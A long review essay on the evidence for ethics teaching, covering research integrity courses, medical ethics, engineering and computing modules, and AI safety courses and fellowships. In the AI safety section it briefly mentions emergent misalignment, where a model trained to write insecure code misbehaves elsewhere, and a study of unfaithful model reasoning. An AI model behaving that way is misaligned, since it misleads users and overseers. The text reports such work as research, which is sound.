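Evaluations of business ethics courses have found smaller effects. Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009) combined 25 of them in *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* and concluded that the programmes had a minimal impact on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. Several of them also worked on the 2009 meta-analysis of science courses, so the different results are probably not due simply to different researchers. Either the business courses were weaker or their evaluators chose outcomes that are harder to change.

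### Many claims about awareness, few about motivation

All these averages depend on what evaluators chose to measure. In *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching*, Crean, Gordijn and Kearns (2024) reviewed 86 publications on teaching research integrity and sorted their claims by the four stages of ethical action. Forty-four of the publications made a claim about at least one stage.

| Stage | Publications claiming that teaching improves it | Of these, number citing evidence | Publications claiming that teaching cannot improve it |
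|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an issue | 36 | 31 | 2 |
| Reasoning about it | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Being motivated to act | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Acting | 13 | 13 | 8 |

Claims about noticing outnumber claims about motivation by six to one, which may be because noticing is easier to teach or because it is easier to ask about in a survey. The claims about action are less well supported than they look, because Crean and colleagues counted a reference to someone else's study as evidence and most studies of behaviour relied on self-report. Crean and colleagues conclude that teaching can reasonably be expected to improve noticing and reasoning, but that motivation and action depend on many things a course does not control.

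Most evaluators also wrote their own tests. In the same review, 38 publications mentioned measures the teachers had developed, and 12 mentioned validated ones, meaning tests that other researchers had checked. A teacher's own test can suit a course better, since a general test of moral reasoning may miss what a course on data handling taught. But if every course has its own test, nobody can compare results across courses.

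The newest review suggests that measures described as validated may lack strong evidence. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) examined 162 articles published up to March 2023, 46 of which described a measure as validated. After checking the evidence and adding suggestions from experts, the reviewers found 15 measures of research practice with any supporting evidence, only three of which had strong evidence.

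Self-ratings can also hide a real gain. A student who discovers on a course how little she knew may rate herself lower at the end than at the start. *Fostering Critical Thinking, Reasoning, and Argumentation Skills through Bioethics Education*, an evaluation of a bioethics curriculum in several schools, addresses this by asking students at the end to rate both their present and earlier selves. Students then apply the same standard to both ratings, but the method also encourages them to report an improvement.

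Elizabeth Wager and Ana Marušić ran into similar problems in their 2016 review of attempts to prevent research misconduct. In Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016), they say that some reports gave only the number and length of the sessions and did not describe the curriculum or how it was taught, so nobody could have repeated such a course even if it had worked. Training on plagiarism was more effective than general training. This makes sense because the rule against plagiarism is fairly clear, students can practise citing and paraphrasing, and a teacher can check their essays instead of asking them how honest they are.

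*A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* reports the research ethicist Michael Kalichman's view that we don't know whether this teaching works. That view is too pessimistic about the effects on knowledge and reasoning, but fair about the effects on conduct.

### Training that may make people worse

The ordinary courses in Mumford and Antes' comparison did not improve decisions, and participants were more likely afterwards to favour responses that involved deception (effect size 1.53), retaliation (1.16) and avoiding responsibility (0.78). *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research* (Antes, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes the same pattern among 173 people on courses across the country. The two reports probably draw on the same project, so the second does not confirm the first independently.

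The researchers invited more than 200 instructors, and 40 enrolled their courses. Instructors who agree to outside testing are probably more confident in their teaching than those who refuse, so self-selection should have made the results look better than average. However, the study had no untaught group, and people who sit a long test twice may take less care the second time.

Antes and colleagues suggest that the courses may have made people overconfident about handling ethical problems, or too sure of their own good character. People who think they can handle a problem alone have less reason to ask for help, and scores for seeking help were among those that fell. But the study did not measure overconfidence, although later papers sometimes cite it as if it had.

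Other evidence shows that people can be much less honest than they believe. Crean and colleagues cite a survey in which 93 percent of participants believed they were honest and trustworthy, while 73 percent of the same people admitted they had recently lied or cheated. A course that tells researchers they are guardians of the truth may strengthen their belief in their own honesty without changing their behaviour.

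In *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* (2019), Bruton, Brown and colleagues tried to use this self-image to discourage conduct that falls short of fraud but distorts results, such as leaving out measurements that did not fit or removing data after seeing the outcome. They expected researchers who had just described their own integrity to feel uncomfortable approving of such practices.

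About 2,800 invitations were sent, and 201 researchers took part. A computer randomly assigned each one to a three-to-five-minute writing task. One group wrote about how they modelled integrity in their work and how this fitted their core ethical standards. The other wrote about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong. Everyone then rated 15 questionable practices on seven-point scales.

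The exercise failed. Researchers who had described their own integrity were slightly more willing to use the practices than the other group (averaging 2.83 against 2.63) and scored higher on a measure of rationalising, or finding excuses for such conduct (2.71 against 2.34). Neither difference was statistically significant, since chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about 13 percent of the time for willingness and 7 percent for rationalising. Bruton and colleagues suggest that people who have just reminded themselves of their virtue may feel free to bend a rule. The data are consistent with this explanation but too weak to establish it.

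The trial is weak evidence about courses, because participants wrote for only a few minutes and the ratings measured stated attitudes. Both groups wrote about ethics, so the trial cannot show whether either task was better than none. In an exploratory analysis of those who wrote about misconduct, researchers who mentioned harm to particular people, such as patients, were less willing to use questionable practices than those who did not (2.21 against 2.89). Picturing a victim may help more than picturing oneself as honest, or those who mentioned patients may have worked with patients and already been more careful.

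Relias Media's *Interventions Aim to Promote Ethical Research Practices* describes a fuller training programme for psychology graduate students, run by two of the same researchers, Donald Sacco and Mitch Brown. It worked better at first, and students who liked the training changed their attitudes more, but the effect seemed to have faded somewhat after a month.

A course can try to guard against overconfidence directly. The Oklahoma trainees learn about personal bias before they learn any decision-making method, and they have to compare their predictions about themselves with Milgram's results. Courses that covered errors of reasoning had a larger average effect, which gives this approach some support, though nobody has taught the same course with and without that session.

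### Medical students and doctors

Medical ethics teachers have an advantage over research ethics teachers because their students meet patients during training, where others can watch what they do, but evaluators have seldom used this advantage. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 studies published between 1990 and 2017. Twelve covered medical students, 12 covered residents (qualified doctors in specialist training), and two covered doctors on the teaching staff.

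Nineteen of the 26 studies found a positive effect, four found none and three had mixed results. Counting four of the 19 as positive is generous. One found improvement on only one of six scales, two found an effect in a pilot that did not last, and one reported a dramatic improvement without giving the statistics. The other 15 had no such problems. All four studies that found no effect measured attitudes or behaviour, and two of them also measured knowledge.

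Only 11 studies had a comparison group, and only five described random assignment. Most participants had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in ethics than their classmates. Two studies used staged clinical examinations, in which an examiner marks how students handle simulated situations, while far more used questionnaires. Moreira and colleagues could not link success to any type of teaching, whether lectures, case discussions or role play, so the medical studies neither support nor contradict the case for structured decision training.

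Eight studies measured the effect again months or years later. It lasted in four and disappeared in three, and the results were mixed in one. The three in which it disappeared all used the same questionnaire on ethics in health care, so their results may not be fully independent.

Moreira and colleagues also cite several studies suggesting that some students and residents become *less* sensitive to ethical issues as their training goes on. They point to workplaces that do not value ethics and to a lack of support from senior staff. Experience on the wards may therefore undo the effect of a first-year course that worked as intended.

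An unchanged average score can also be a bad sign. College students' scores on the Defining Issues Test normally rise between their first and last years, so if a medical school's students had the same average score at the end as at the start, they would be falling behind other students their age. A before-and-after comparison alone would miss this.

### Research that other people could misuse

Most research ethics courses concern a researcher's own misconduct. Lena has done nothing wrong, but a stranger might misuse her results. Biologists call such work dual-use research, because the same findings can protect people or harm them. Biosecurity teaching tries to help scientists recognise it and decide what to do. This teaching is the part of scientific training closest to AI risk, because a capable system or a published method can also do harm its makers never intended.

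The evidence on case-based training applies only partly to teaching about AI risk. The Oklahoma test measures decisions about data, studies, professional conduct and business. A biologist could do well in all four areas without having to consider whether someone could turn her results into a weapon. In van Loon and colleagues' review, all 15 measures covered research integrity, such as honest reporting, while only some covered research ethics, the wider moral problems of doing research. Good scores on these tests are therefore evidence that people can learn to reason through a research problem, but not that they would spot a dangerous result.

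Feedback is also harder to give. In a dispute over authorship, an instructor can point to a code that most journals accept. But informed people disagree about whether Lena should publish her method, and the answer may depend on facts that only a government agency knows. An instructor can still tell a trainee that she forgot to consider the vaccine makers or didn't think to ask the biosafety committee, since these are errors whatever the final decision is.

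An evaluator of biosecurity teaching would need tasks for noticing and action, the stages that the existing tests leave out. To measure noticing, the evaluator could ask biologists to review the science in a set of mostly ordinary research summaries that includes a few worrying ones, and record who raises a security concern without being prompted. To measure action, a university could compare how often taught and untaught laboratories consult the biosafety committee over the following years. More consultations would be encouraging, but the committee would have to judge whether the cases deserved its attention, because a course that taught biologists to report everything would also increase consultations.

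## Ethics teaching inside engineering and computing degrees

Research integrity training usually reaches people who have already started a research career, but engineering and computing students can study ethics earlier, during their degree. Departments can teach it in three ways. A stand-alone ethics course spends a full term on the subject. An embedded ethics module is a short ethics lesson inside a technical course and tied to its content, such as a class on biased hiring software within a machine learning course. A department can also spread ethics teaching across every year of the degree.

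Whether ethics is taught as a separate course or as modules within technical courses affects which students it reaches. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, point out that computing degrees have little room for another course, and that few computing lecturers have the training or the wish to teach one. Students often find a compulsory ethics course irrelevant, while an optional one mostly attracts students who already care about ethics. A module reaches everyone taking the technical course, but it may last only an hour or two.

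Few researchers have directly compared ethics modules with full-semester courses. Drake and colleagues did so at one university in 2005, using the Defining Issues Test. Neither format did significantly better than a control group, according to *Impact of Different Curricular Approaches to Ethics Education on Ethical Reasoning Ability* (Bielby, Harding and colleagues, 2011). *Exploring the Relations between Ethical Reasoning and Moral Intuitions*, Rockwell Clancy and Qin Zhu's evaluation of a course in Shanghai (not their similarly titled survey of 454 first-year students), cites the 2005 study and a 2009 meta-analysis by Antes and colleagues for the view that separate courses work better than modules but that extra hours do not necessarily help. Since the 2005 study found no significant benefit from either format, the case for separate courses has to rest on the meta-analysis.

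### Counting ethics lessons at 18 universities

Bielby and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 3,341 engineering students at 18 American institutions. Each student reported which of 27 kinds of ethics lesson they had received. These were nine formats, such as a professor's lecture, a film or a role play, in each of introductory, advanced and capstone courses. In capstone courses, students carry out a large project at the end of the degree. The students also took the 1999 version of the Defining Issues Test, and the researchers compared their N2 scores.

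Students who had encountered more kinds of ethics lesson scored slightly lower, by 0.19 points for each additional kind, on a test where the standard deviation among college students is about 14. The difference per additional kind was 0.57 points among first-year students, 0.70 among second-year students and 0.40 among third-year students, with no drop among final-year students.

Bielby and colleagues suggest that beginners know too little engineering to make use of an ethics discussion. Careless answers could also explain the result. A first-year student who ticks a dozen kinds of lesson after a few months at university may not be reading the questions closely, which would lower the reasoning score too. The researchers surveyed each student only once, so they could not tell whether any lesson had changed anyone.

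The format and timing of the lessons seemed to matter more than their number. The table shows the difference in N2 score between students who had received each kind of lesson and those who had not.

| Format | Introductory course | Advanced course | Capstone course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk by a professor | +0.3 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Talk by an experienced engineer | −1.6 | +0.8 | +2.7 |
| Group discussion | −0.2 | +0.2 | +2.7 |
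| In-class game | −3.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Online module or simulation | −3.4 | −1.2 | −3.3 |

The differences of 1.6 points or more were statistically significant, except the one for online modules in capstone courses. But the capstone column overstates the benefit of those lessons, because mostly final-year students take capstone courses, and Bielby and colleagues adjusted for sex, race and school grades but not for year of study. *Measuring ethical development of engineering students across universities and class years* (2022) found that reasoning scores change between the first year and the last. Among final-year students alone, the engineer's talk and the group discussion were still associated with scores more than two points higher, but gaps that large would occur by chance between 5 and 10 percent of the time.

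A more useful result is that students scored higher when they remembered a lesson that had demanded more thought. The researchers asked students to pick the lesson they would be most likely to recall when facing a dilemma, and to say what it had required of them, from remembering facts, through applying and analysing them, to justifying a decision of their own. Each step up went with about 0.56 more points. The difference from bottom to top was 3.4 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the pattern was similar in every year. This fits the evidence from research ethics, where courses that taught a method for making decisions did better than general discussion, though strong reasoners may also remember their lessons as more demanding.

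Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024) report in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* that when the same project surveyed 450 of its students again two years later, the students' reasoning scores had risen but their knowledge of engineering ethics had not. They did more volunteering and community work, but they also appeared more likely to cheat, which a department would have missed if it had measured only reasoning.

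### Concern for the public during an engineering degree

Students also learn from the rest of their degree what their profession values. Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage?*, followed 245 students who started engineering in 2003 at four very different colleges in Massachusetts: MIT, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Olin College and the women's college Smith. In their first and third years, she asked them to rate on a five-point scale how important various concerns were to a successful career. The average rating for understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94, while the rating for professional and ethical responsibilities fell much less, from 4.31 to 4.19.

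She also asked the students how important various subjects were to their degree programmes. In the third year they rated ethical and social issues at 2.95 out of 4 and the foundations of mathematics and science at 3.76. Cech concludes that the programmes' lack of emphasis on ethics caused students to care less about the public.

Her data don't establish that cause. She measured each programme's emphasis by asking its students, and a student who has lost interest in ethics may also notice less of it in class. The study had no comparison group from other degrees, so it can't rule out that idealism fades in the first years of university whatever the subject. First-year students also answered near the top of the scale, which left more room for a fall than for a rise.

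The study ran for longer. In her 2014 article *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech again argues that students' interest in public welfare may decline during the degree. According to a summary of the article, that interest did not return among graduates who took engineering jobs, and the four colleges differed little despite their different missions.

Howland and colleagues surveyed 226 students in their first, fifth and eighth semesters at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines. From 2015 to 2019, the students' social consciousness held steady and their knowledge of ethics rose modestly. At every stage, they rated health and safety as the most important consideration in engineering.

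Neither study is clearly the better guide. Howland and colleagues lost 70 percent of their initial 757 students, and people who complete three surveys in four years are probably more conscientious than their classmates. Their students also started university 12 years after Cech's, when the harms of technology were more often in the news. The two teams also asked students different questions. At most, the later study shows that a decline isn't inevitable.

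In *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, Frye and Streiner (2026) asked 1,675 first-year students in the United States, the Netherlands and China Cech's three career questions and what ethics teaching they had already had. Students who had been taught ethics as part of other courses rated all three kinds of public concern higher. Their odds of giving a higher rating to professional and ethical responsibilities were 1.76 times those of other students. A general ethics or philosophy course made no detectable difference to any of the three ratings. A dedicated course in ethics for technical professions was clearly linked only to students' ratings of the importance of understanding how people use machines.

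This is the most direct evidence that embedding ethics in other courses goes with more concern for the public. But the students were in their first year, so much of their ethics teaching must have happened at school and could have taken almost any form. Country made a bigger difference than any kind of teaching. American students gave the highest ratings and Dutch students the lowest, so if embedded lessons are more common in American schools, differences between countries may explain part of the link.

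### A compulsory course in Shanghai

Clancy and Zhu evaluated a semester-long course in global engineering ethics at a joint institute of the University of Michigan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Students start with cases from around the world and work out principles from them, whereas many engineering ethics courses start with professional codes or philosophical theories and apply them to disasters, mostly Western ones.

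Clancy's first evaluation of the course produced 28 usable pairs of surveys, and a second class added 71, for a total of 99. On the engineering version of the reasoning test, the Shanghai students' average N2 score rose from 2.40 to 3.37, an effect size of 0.60. Part of the rise came from giving less weight to self-interest. Clancy and Zhu compared them with 319 students from the American trial of the test, who started higher, at 2.97, and finished their courses at about the same level, 3.41.

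The rise is large by the standards of moral reasoning research, and since the course was compulsory, it can't be due to keen students choosing to enrol. But there was no comparison group in Shanghai, and the analysis left out more than half of those who filled in a survey.

Language complicates the comparison with the Americans. In *Ethical Reasoning, Moral Intuitions, and Foreign Language in Global Engineering Education*, Clancy, Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned 47 students in the Netherlands and China to take the same test in either English or their own language. Those who took it in English averaged 3.04, against 2.13 for those who used their own language. That gap is nearly as big as the gain from the Shanghai course, but with so few students it could be chance, which alone would produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time. A larger study by the same project, *The Relations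 between Ethical Reasoning, Moral Intuitions, and Foreign Language*, also linked higher scores to working in a foreign language. The Shanghai students took the test in English both times, so language does not explain their improvement, but it may have helped them catch up with the Americans.

The course also changed moral intuitions, the quick reactions people have before they reason. The researchers measured five kinds on a scale from 0 to 5. Concern for fairness rose from 3.32 to 3.57 and concern for loyalty from 3.05 to 3.38, while concern for care barely changed. Clancy and Zhu find the joint rise in fairness and loyalty somewhat surprising, because the two seem opposed. An engineer who discovers that her employer has hidden a fault would feel both, and survey averages don't show which would influence her more.

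The three-country study found that students in China cared more about loyalty, authority and sanctity than those in the United States or the Netherlands, and less about care and fairness. American students had the highest reasoning scores. Students with some ethics education showed less self-interested reasoning, and the researchers conclude that teachers should aim to reduce such reasoning rather than to raise reasoning scores in general.

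Such national differences can be mistaken for effects of teaching. *Exploring the Relationship between Moral Intuitions and Ethics Education* (Frye and Streiner, 2025) compared the moral intuitions of 1,668 first-year students in the same three countries. Those who had received any formal ethics teaching scored 0.35 points higher on loyalty than those who had not. Chinese students averaged 3.25 on loyalty and American students 2.39, so this gap would appear even if teaching had no effect, provided a larger share of the Chinese students had been taught ethics. Students who had been taught ethics within other courses scored about 0.2 points higher on care and fairness, while those who had taken a general ethics course scored the same as those who had not. Frye and Streiner did not test whether any of these gaps could be due to chance.

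### Short modules in computing courses

Computing departments have put most of their recent effort into embedded modules. The University of Toronto's programme includes a module on the ethical trade-offs of pandemic contact tracing and another on how to justify the design of an app that warns people of possible exposure. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises three studies of the programme, by Diane Horton and colleagues.

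The first, from 2022, covered two modules in an early programming course. Afterwards, students were more interested in ethics and technology, and more confident about identifying, raising and discussing ethical issues. The second, from 2023, covered students who had met modules in several courses. Horton and colleagues found that more modules were not necessarily better, although repetition is one of the main arguments for embedding ethics across a degree. A modest number, spaced out over the degree, might be enough to keep interest and confidence high.

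That result probably reflects the measure more than the teaching. A student who is fairly sure that ethics matters after one module has little room to become surer after the third. Performance on a harder task, such as finding the fault in an unfamiliar design, might still improve with each module. The Toronto finding is a good reason not to add modules just to improve attitudes, but it is weak evidence about skills.

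For the third study, in 2024, Horton and colleagues asked students who had been on work or research placements whether the modules had led them to learn more about ethics on their own and helped them to recognise and deal with ethical issues at work. The answers suggested that modules can have such effects, although the researchers say the question needs more research. Because students reported these benefits themselves, a student who has just dealt with an awkward situation at work may credit a class that had little to do with it, and one who failed to notice a problem would have nothing to report.

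Kopec and colleagues tested a similar programme at Northeastern University in Boston in the autumn of 2021. Two ethics lecturers ran modules of at most two class periods in five computing courses, including artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. In the artificial intelligence course, students first discussed how a self-driving car should choose between victims in an unavoidable crash. They then listed everyone the design would affect and identified where those people's interests conflict. In the second class they examined real systems, including a tool that screens families for child welfare services, and looked for places where bias could have entered. Afterwards each student analysed an AI application of their choice, such as a care robot or an autonomous weapon.

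The programme aims to correct four beliefs that its teachers often meet among computing students: that technology is neutral, so only its users can be blamed; that ethics can wait for the compliance team; that anything legal is acceptable; and that every moral problem has a technical fix. Students rated statements on these subjects from 1 to 5 before and after the module.

| Statement | Before | After |
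|---|---|---|
| All technology design is value-laden at several points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Every design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from other disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to major in computing (check question) | 3.63 | 3.71 |

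The last statement is a useful check that more evaluators should include. A module cannot change how sure students were before they enrolled, so any change in the answers is noise or a tendency to give higher ratings the second time. Answers to this statement rose by 0.08, as much as answers on moral implications. Only answers to the statements about value-laden design and the law changed significantly more than answers to the check question. Many students had already given the strongest possible answer to most of the statements before the module began.

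Kopec and colleagues also asked students whether the module had helped them. On average, students agreed that it had improved their ability to notice ethical implications (4.13) and had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers (4.03). To check whether students were just being polite, the researchers also asked whether the module had improved their programming. Most students did not think so (2.58 on average), and the researchers conclude that politeness is not a legitimate concern. This check is weaker than the one about choosing a major, because even students eager to please an ethics lecturer would have had no reason to say that the module had improved their programming.

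The final data came from 189 students, fewer than half of those enrolled, and the study had no comparison group and no follow-up after the course ended. It is more convincing as evidence that a smaller university could staff the modules, since each lecturer spent the equivalent of one course a semester on them and the university had no doctoral students in philosophy to help.

Nobody measured what the Northeastern students remembered the following year, but a study in Dublin did test students' later recall. In the spring of 2021, 175 first-year computing students at Technological University Dublin discussed four cases about ethical problems in programming. *Measuring the Longitudinal Impact of Teaching Programming Ethics to First Year Students* (2022) reports what students recalled six months later. Some remembered almost nothing about the cases but did remember general ethical themes. Others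 remembered both the lessons and the issues in detail.

The researchers take this as support for spreading ethics through the degree, so that later courses remind students of the ideas. Reminders are a sensible response to forgetting, but the study did not test them. Forgetting the details may also do little harm if students keep the habit of asking who could be hurt. The "general themes" they remembered after six months might include that habit, or only the fact that the class had been about ethics.

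### A semester of technology ethics at Princeton

The computing study with the strongest design, *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025), used a comparison group to evaluate a stand-alone undergraduate course that 132 students took in spring 2023. The students read moral philosophy and studied harms such as biased facial recognition and the loss of privacy. One topic was the long-term threat from AI. They also role-played a software team making decisions with little information, and learned about organisations in which whistleblowers struggled or never came forward.

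At the end of term, 67 students from the course and 315 comparison students with similar majors and backgrounds each read four scenarios about developing a product, such as facial recognition software. The answers in the table are on a seven-point scale.

| Answer | Ethics course | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| The situation involves ethical issues | 5.77 | 5.20 |
| I would rely on deliberation | 5.82 | 5.43 |
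| I would rely on intuition | 3.54 | 4.05 |
| The long-term consequences are predictable | 3.49 | 4.10 |
| I would look for more information first | 6.13 | 5.72 |
| I would consider the organisation's goals | 4.74 | 5.13 |
| I would consider society's goals | 5.72 | 5.36 |

The gap on the first line, which the researchers call moral awareness, was the largest relative to the spread of answers, at roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The pattern on intuition and deliberation resembles what Oktar and colleagues found among Princeton students taking a general ethics course. The two groups were about equally confident in their ability to decide. A course that makes students see more uncertainty without making them more confident is encouraging, given the worry that research ethics courses may produce overconfidence.

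An ethical problem is easier to recognize when someone points it out, so Foster-Hanson and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario, one that described the ethical concern and one that did not. Every student read two scenarios that left out the concern, then two that described it. A course that taught students to find hidden problems should help them with the first two.

The paper's results and discussion are hard to reconcile. In the results, students from the course rated the situations as more ethical overall, and the size of the gap did not differ detectably between the two versions. In the discussion, the researchers say they found no significant difference between the groups on the unlabelled scenarios. They suggest that the sample may have been too small, or that one course may not be enough for students with little real-world experience. The results section doesn't report a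 separate comparison for the unlabelled scenarios, but the figures it does report fit a similar gap on both versions better than a gap that disappeared on the unlabelled one.

The ratings were a poor test of whether students notice ethical problems in any case, because asking whether a situation involves ethics tells them what to look for. Their written answers are more informative. After each scenario, students listed the factors that a developer should consider, and for the unlabelled scenarios they did so before any question had mentioned ethics. Students from the course were more likely to use words such as "fairness", "bias" or "justice", whichever version they had read. This is modest evidence that the course helped them notice problems on their own. It may also show that they had picked up the vocabulary, since the researchers counted words and did not check whether students had found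 the actual flaw.

The researchers had planned to survey students at both ends of the term, but only 33 students from the course completed both surveys, so they compared the groups only at the end. Among the students with earlier data, the two groups started out much alike, except that those on the ethics course were less open-minded, but with 33 people only a large difference would have been detectable. Students had chosen the course, and only about half of them took part in the study. The researchers say they can't draw causal conclusions.

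The course may also have made students more pessimistic about the industry. Compared with the comparison students, they thought developers normally give more weight to their own careers. This is unsurprising after a term of reading about silenced whistleblowers, and it may well be accurate. Foster-Hanson and colleagues find hope in the students' own priorities, which leaned towards society. But a graduate who expects colleagues to put their careers first could either speak up or decide that doing so would be pointless, and the survey did not measure which response was more likely.

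### Ethics throughout a machine learning course

A graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder built ethics further into the technical work than a visiting module does. *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) describes the spring 2024 course, in which most assignments had an ethical part. In one, students predicted from voice and bodily signals how employable a job candidate would seem, then discussed what would happen if companies used such a system. For the final project, teams had to build a model that detected depression from speech, check whether it leaked personal information or worked worse for some groups, and try ways to reduce the bias.

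Students' answers to the 28 survey statements showed no significant change in attitudes. They agreed strongly at the start that designers should think about ethics, with an average of 2.5 on a scale from −3 to +3, so their scores had little room to rise.

The survey also asked for short essays. In one, a company has built a system that ranks job applicants by their CVs and will interview only the top ten. Students had to say what questions or concerns they would raise, without being told what the problem was. A marker gave each concern 1 point for a bare mention such as "privacy is a concern", 2 for an explanation, and 3 for an analysis of how it conflicts with other aims. The average score rose from 1.4 to 1.6. For the 33 students who answered both times, the average gain was about 0.44 times the standard deviation of their individual changes.

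The average number of concerns students raised rose only slightly, from 1.69 to 1.74. On this evidence, the course taught students to explain the problems they already saw but did little to help them notice new ones.

The gain in depth is small and somewhat uncertain. Of the 86 students in the course, 38 answered at the start and 66 at the end, and the researchers could not rule out that some students had used AI to write their essays. When a second marker scored the depth of comments about fairness, the scores matched the first marker's only about half the time, so the researchers left that theme out of the analysis, even though it was one of the main subjects of the course.

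The most useful finding for other evaluators is that students who agreed most strongly with statements that ethics matters did not write deeper essays. An evaluator who used only the essays would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether the course worked from one who used only the attitude statements.

### Which arrangement for which outcome

None of these researchers randomly assigned students to a course or a module, so any ranking of the two is provisional, and it depends on the outcome. Embedded modules have the better evidence for increasing students' interest in ethics and their confidence about handling ethical issues. Studies at Toronto and Northeastern both found improvements after a few hours of teaching, in classes that students had taken for other reasons. But these are also the easiest outcomes to improve, and the checks at Northeastern suggest that part of the change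 is noise. Confidence is also a doubtful goal on its own. Toronto students felt more able to handle ethical issues after two lessons, while Princeton students were no more confident after a whole semester but were more aware of how hard it is to predict consequences.

The best evidence on whether ethics teaching helps students notice ethical problems comes from the stand-alone course at Princeton, because it had a comparison group and some of its scenarios did not point out the problem. The Colorado course, which included ethics in most of its assignments, did not increase the number of concerns students raised.

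Neither a course nor a module is clearly better for improving students' reasoning. The Shanghai course produced the largest gain, but the only direct comparison, by Drake and colleagues, found that neither format helped. What students had to do may matter more than the format. The survey of 18 universities linked higher scores to lessons that made students justify a decision. The Colorado students, who had to test their own models for bias, wrote deeper essays, but their opinions did not change.

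Spreading ethics lessons across the degree has the least support as a method in its own right. The survey of 18 universities gives no reason to think adding lessons helps by itself, and the Toronto researchers found that a few lessons were probably enough to influence attitudes. The best argument for spreading them out is that students forget, and a lesson in the final year, when they know enough engineering to use it, could remind them of what they learned in the first.

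A department that wants all its students to take ethics seriously can therefore start with a few modules at modest cost. If it also wants graduates who can spot problems that nobody has pointed out, it will probably need a longer and more demanding course. That course may work even if it is compulsory, since the students in Shanghai had to attend theirs and still improved.

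## AI safety courses and fellowships for future practitioners

AI safety courses and fellowships attract people who already want to work on preventing serious harm from AI, or are considering it, whereas most ethics teaching in computing degrees reaches students who enrolled to learn something else. Organisers of AI safety courses and fellowships usually judge success by students' ratings or by how many graduates find jobs in the field.

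### Papers, code and mentors

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. The head teaching assistant describes it in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Applicants had to reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Of the 274 people who filled in an interest form, about 70 took the course.

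The class met once a week for three hours. Students read recent papers beforehand, then heard a lecture, often from a guest who worked at an AI company or a safety research group. Most weeks, about four students also presented a small experiment on that week's topic. For the midterm assignment, students reproduced one of five papers with a variation, such as checking whether the result held for a different model. For the final project, groups of two to four wrote a research paper and presented a poster. One project examined whether the reasoning a model writes out accurately describes how it reached its answer.

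The teaching assistant thinks this work suits a university because many AI safety papers report only that a method worked. Students who rerun the experiment can find out when the method stops working.

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week graduate course at a private university in Japan that starts with machine learning and moves on to generative models and alignment. Students attend lectures and invited talks, hold group discussions, and finish with a project in which they evaluate a risk and plan how to reduce it.

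ARENA, a full-time programme in London, puts more emphasis on programming. Its 2026 course lasted five weeks, and participants worked through most of the exercises in pairs.

| Week | Subject | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Neural networks | Build and train networks |
| 2 | Interpretability | Trace how a language model's inner parts produce its answers |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning | Write the algorithms that train a model through rewards |
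| 4 | Evaluations | Design tests for dangerous abilities or aims and run them on current models |
| 5 | Project | Carry out a short piece of research and plan a career |

Fellowships rely more on mentoring than courses do. MATS, one of the largest, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round, and the fellows spend most of their time on mentor-supervised research. BlueDot Impact instead runs online discussion courses of 25 to 40 hours, which more than 10,000 people have taken.

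### High ratings and judgement

Of the 65 students enrolled in Harvard's course, 44 responded to its official evaluation (Harvard, 2025). The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Of the 32 who answered a question about their future study or work, 18 said the course had affected their plans "very much so" or "quite a bit".

High ratings show that students found the course worthwhile, but students who accept the lecturers' opinions without question may be just as satisfied as those who learn to test them. One student complained that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and said that posting almost every class on YouTube kept discussion tame. This was a minority view, since 29 of 31 students agreed that most of their classmates listened with an open mind. But the teaching assistant's own survey,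 which 21 students answered, showed a fairly strong desire for more time to challenge the guest speakers.

Students described different changes in their views. One now thought AI safety was the world's most important problem. Another had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI". A third took some risks of misalignment more seriously but still expected the main harms to be job losses, scams and cyberattacks. An average worry score would not have shown these differences.

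Tan and colleagues also relied on an end-of-course survey, in which students reported learning a lot and enjoying the course. One student project later became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The paper is better evidence of skill than the survey because reviewers outside the course accepted it, but one successful project is weak evidence about the other students.

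The 26 people who finished ARENA rated their own skills out of 10 before the programme and again on the last day. The average rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations. Some of the gain must be real, since it's hard to write this kind of code for weeks without improving. But the ratings measure confidence, and a significant minority of participants said afterwards that they had underestimated themselves at the start, which would exaggerate the gain.

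Participants can also become confident in a subject without gaining the judgement it requires. Of the three main technical subjects, they ended up most confident about evaluations, yet some asked for more guidance on how to tell a strong evaluation from a weak one. Engineers need that judgement to decide whether a passed safety test is meaningful.

### The same risks with and without a label

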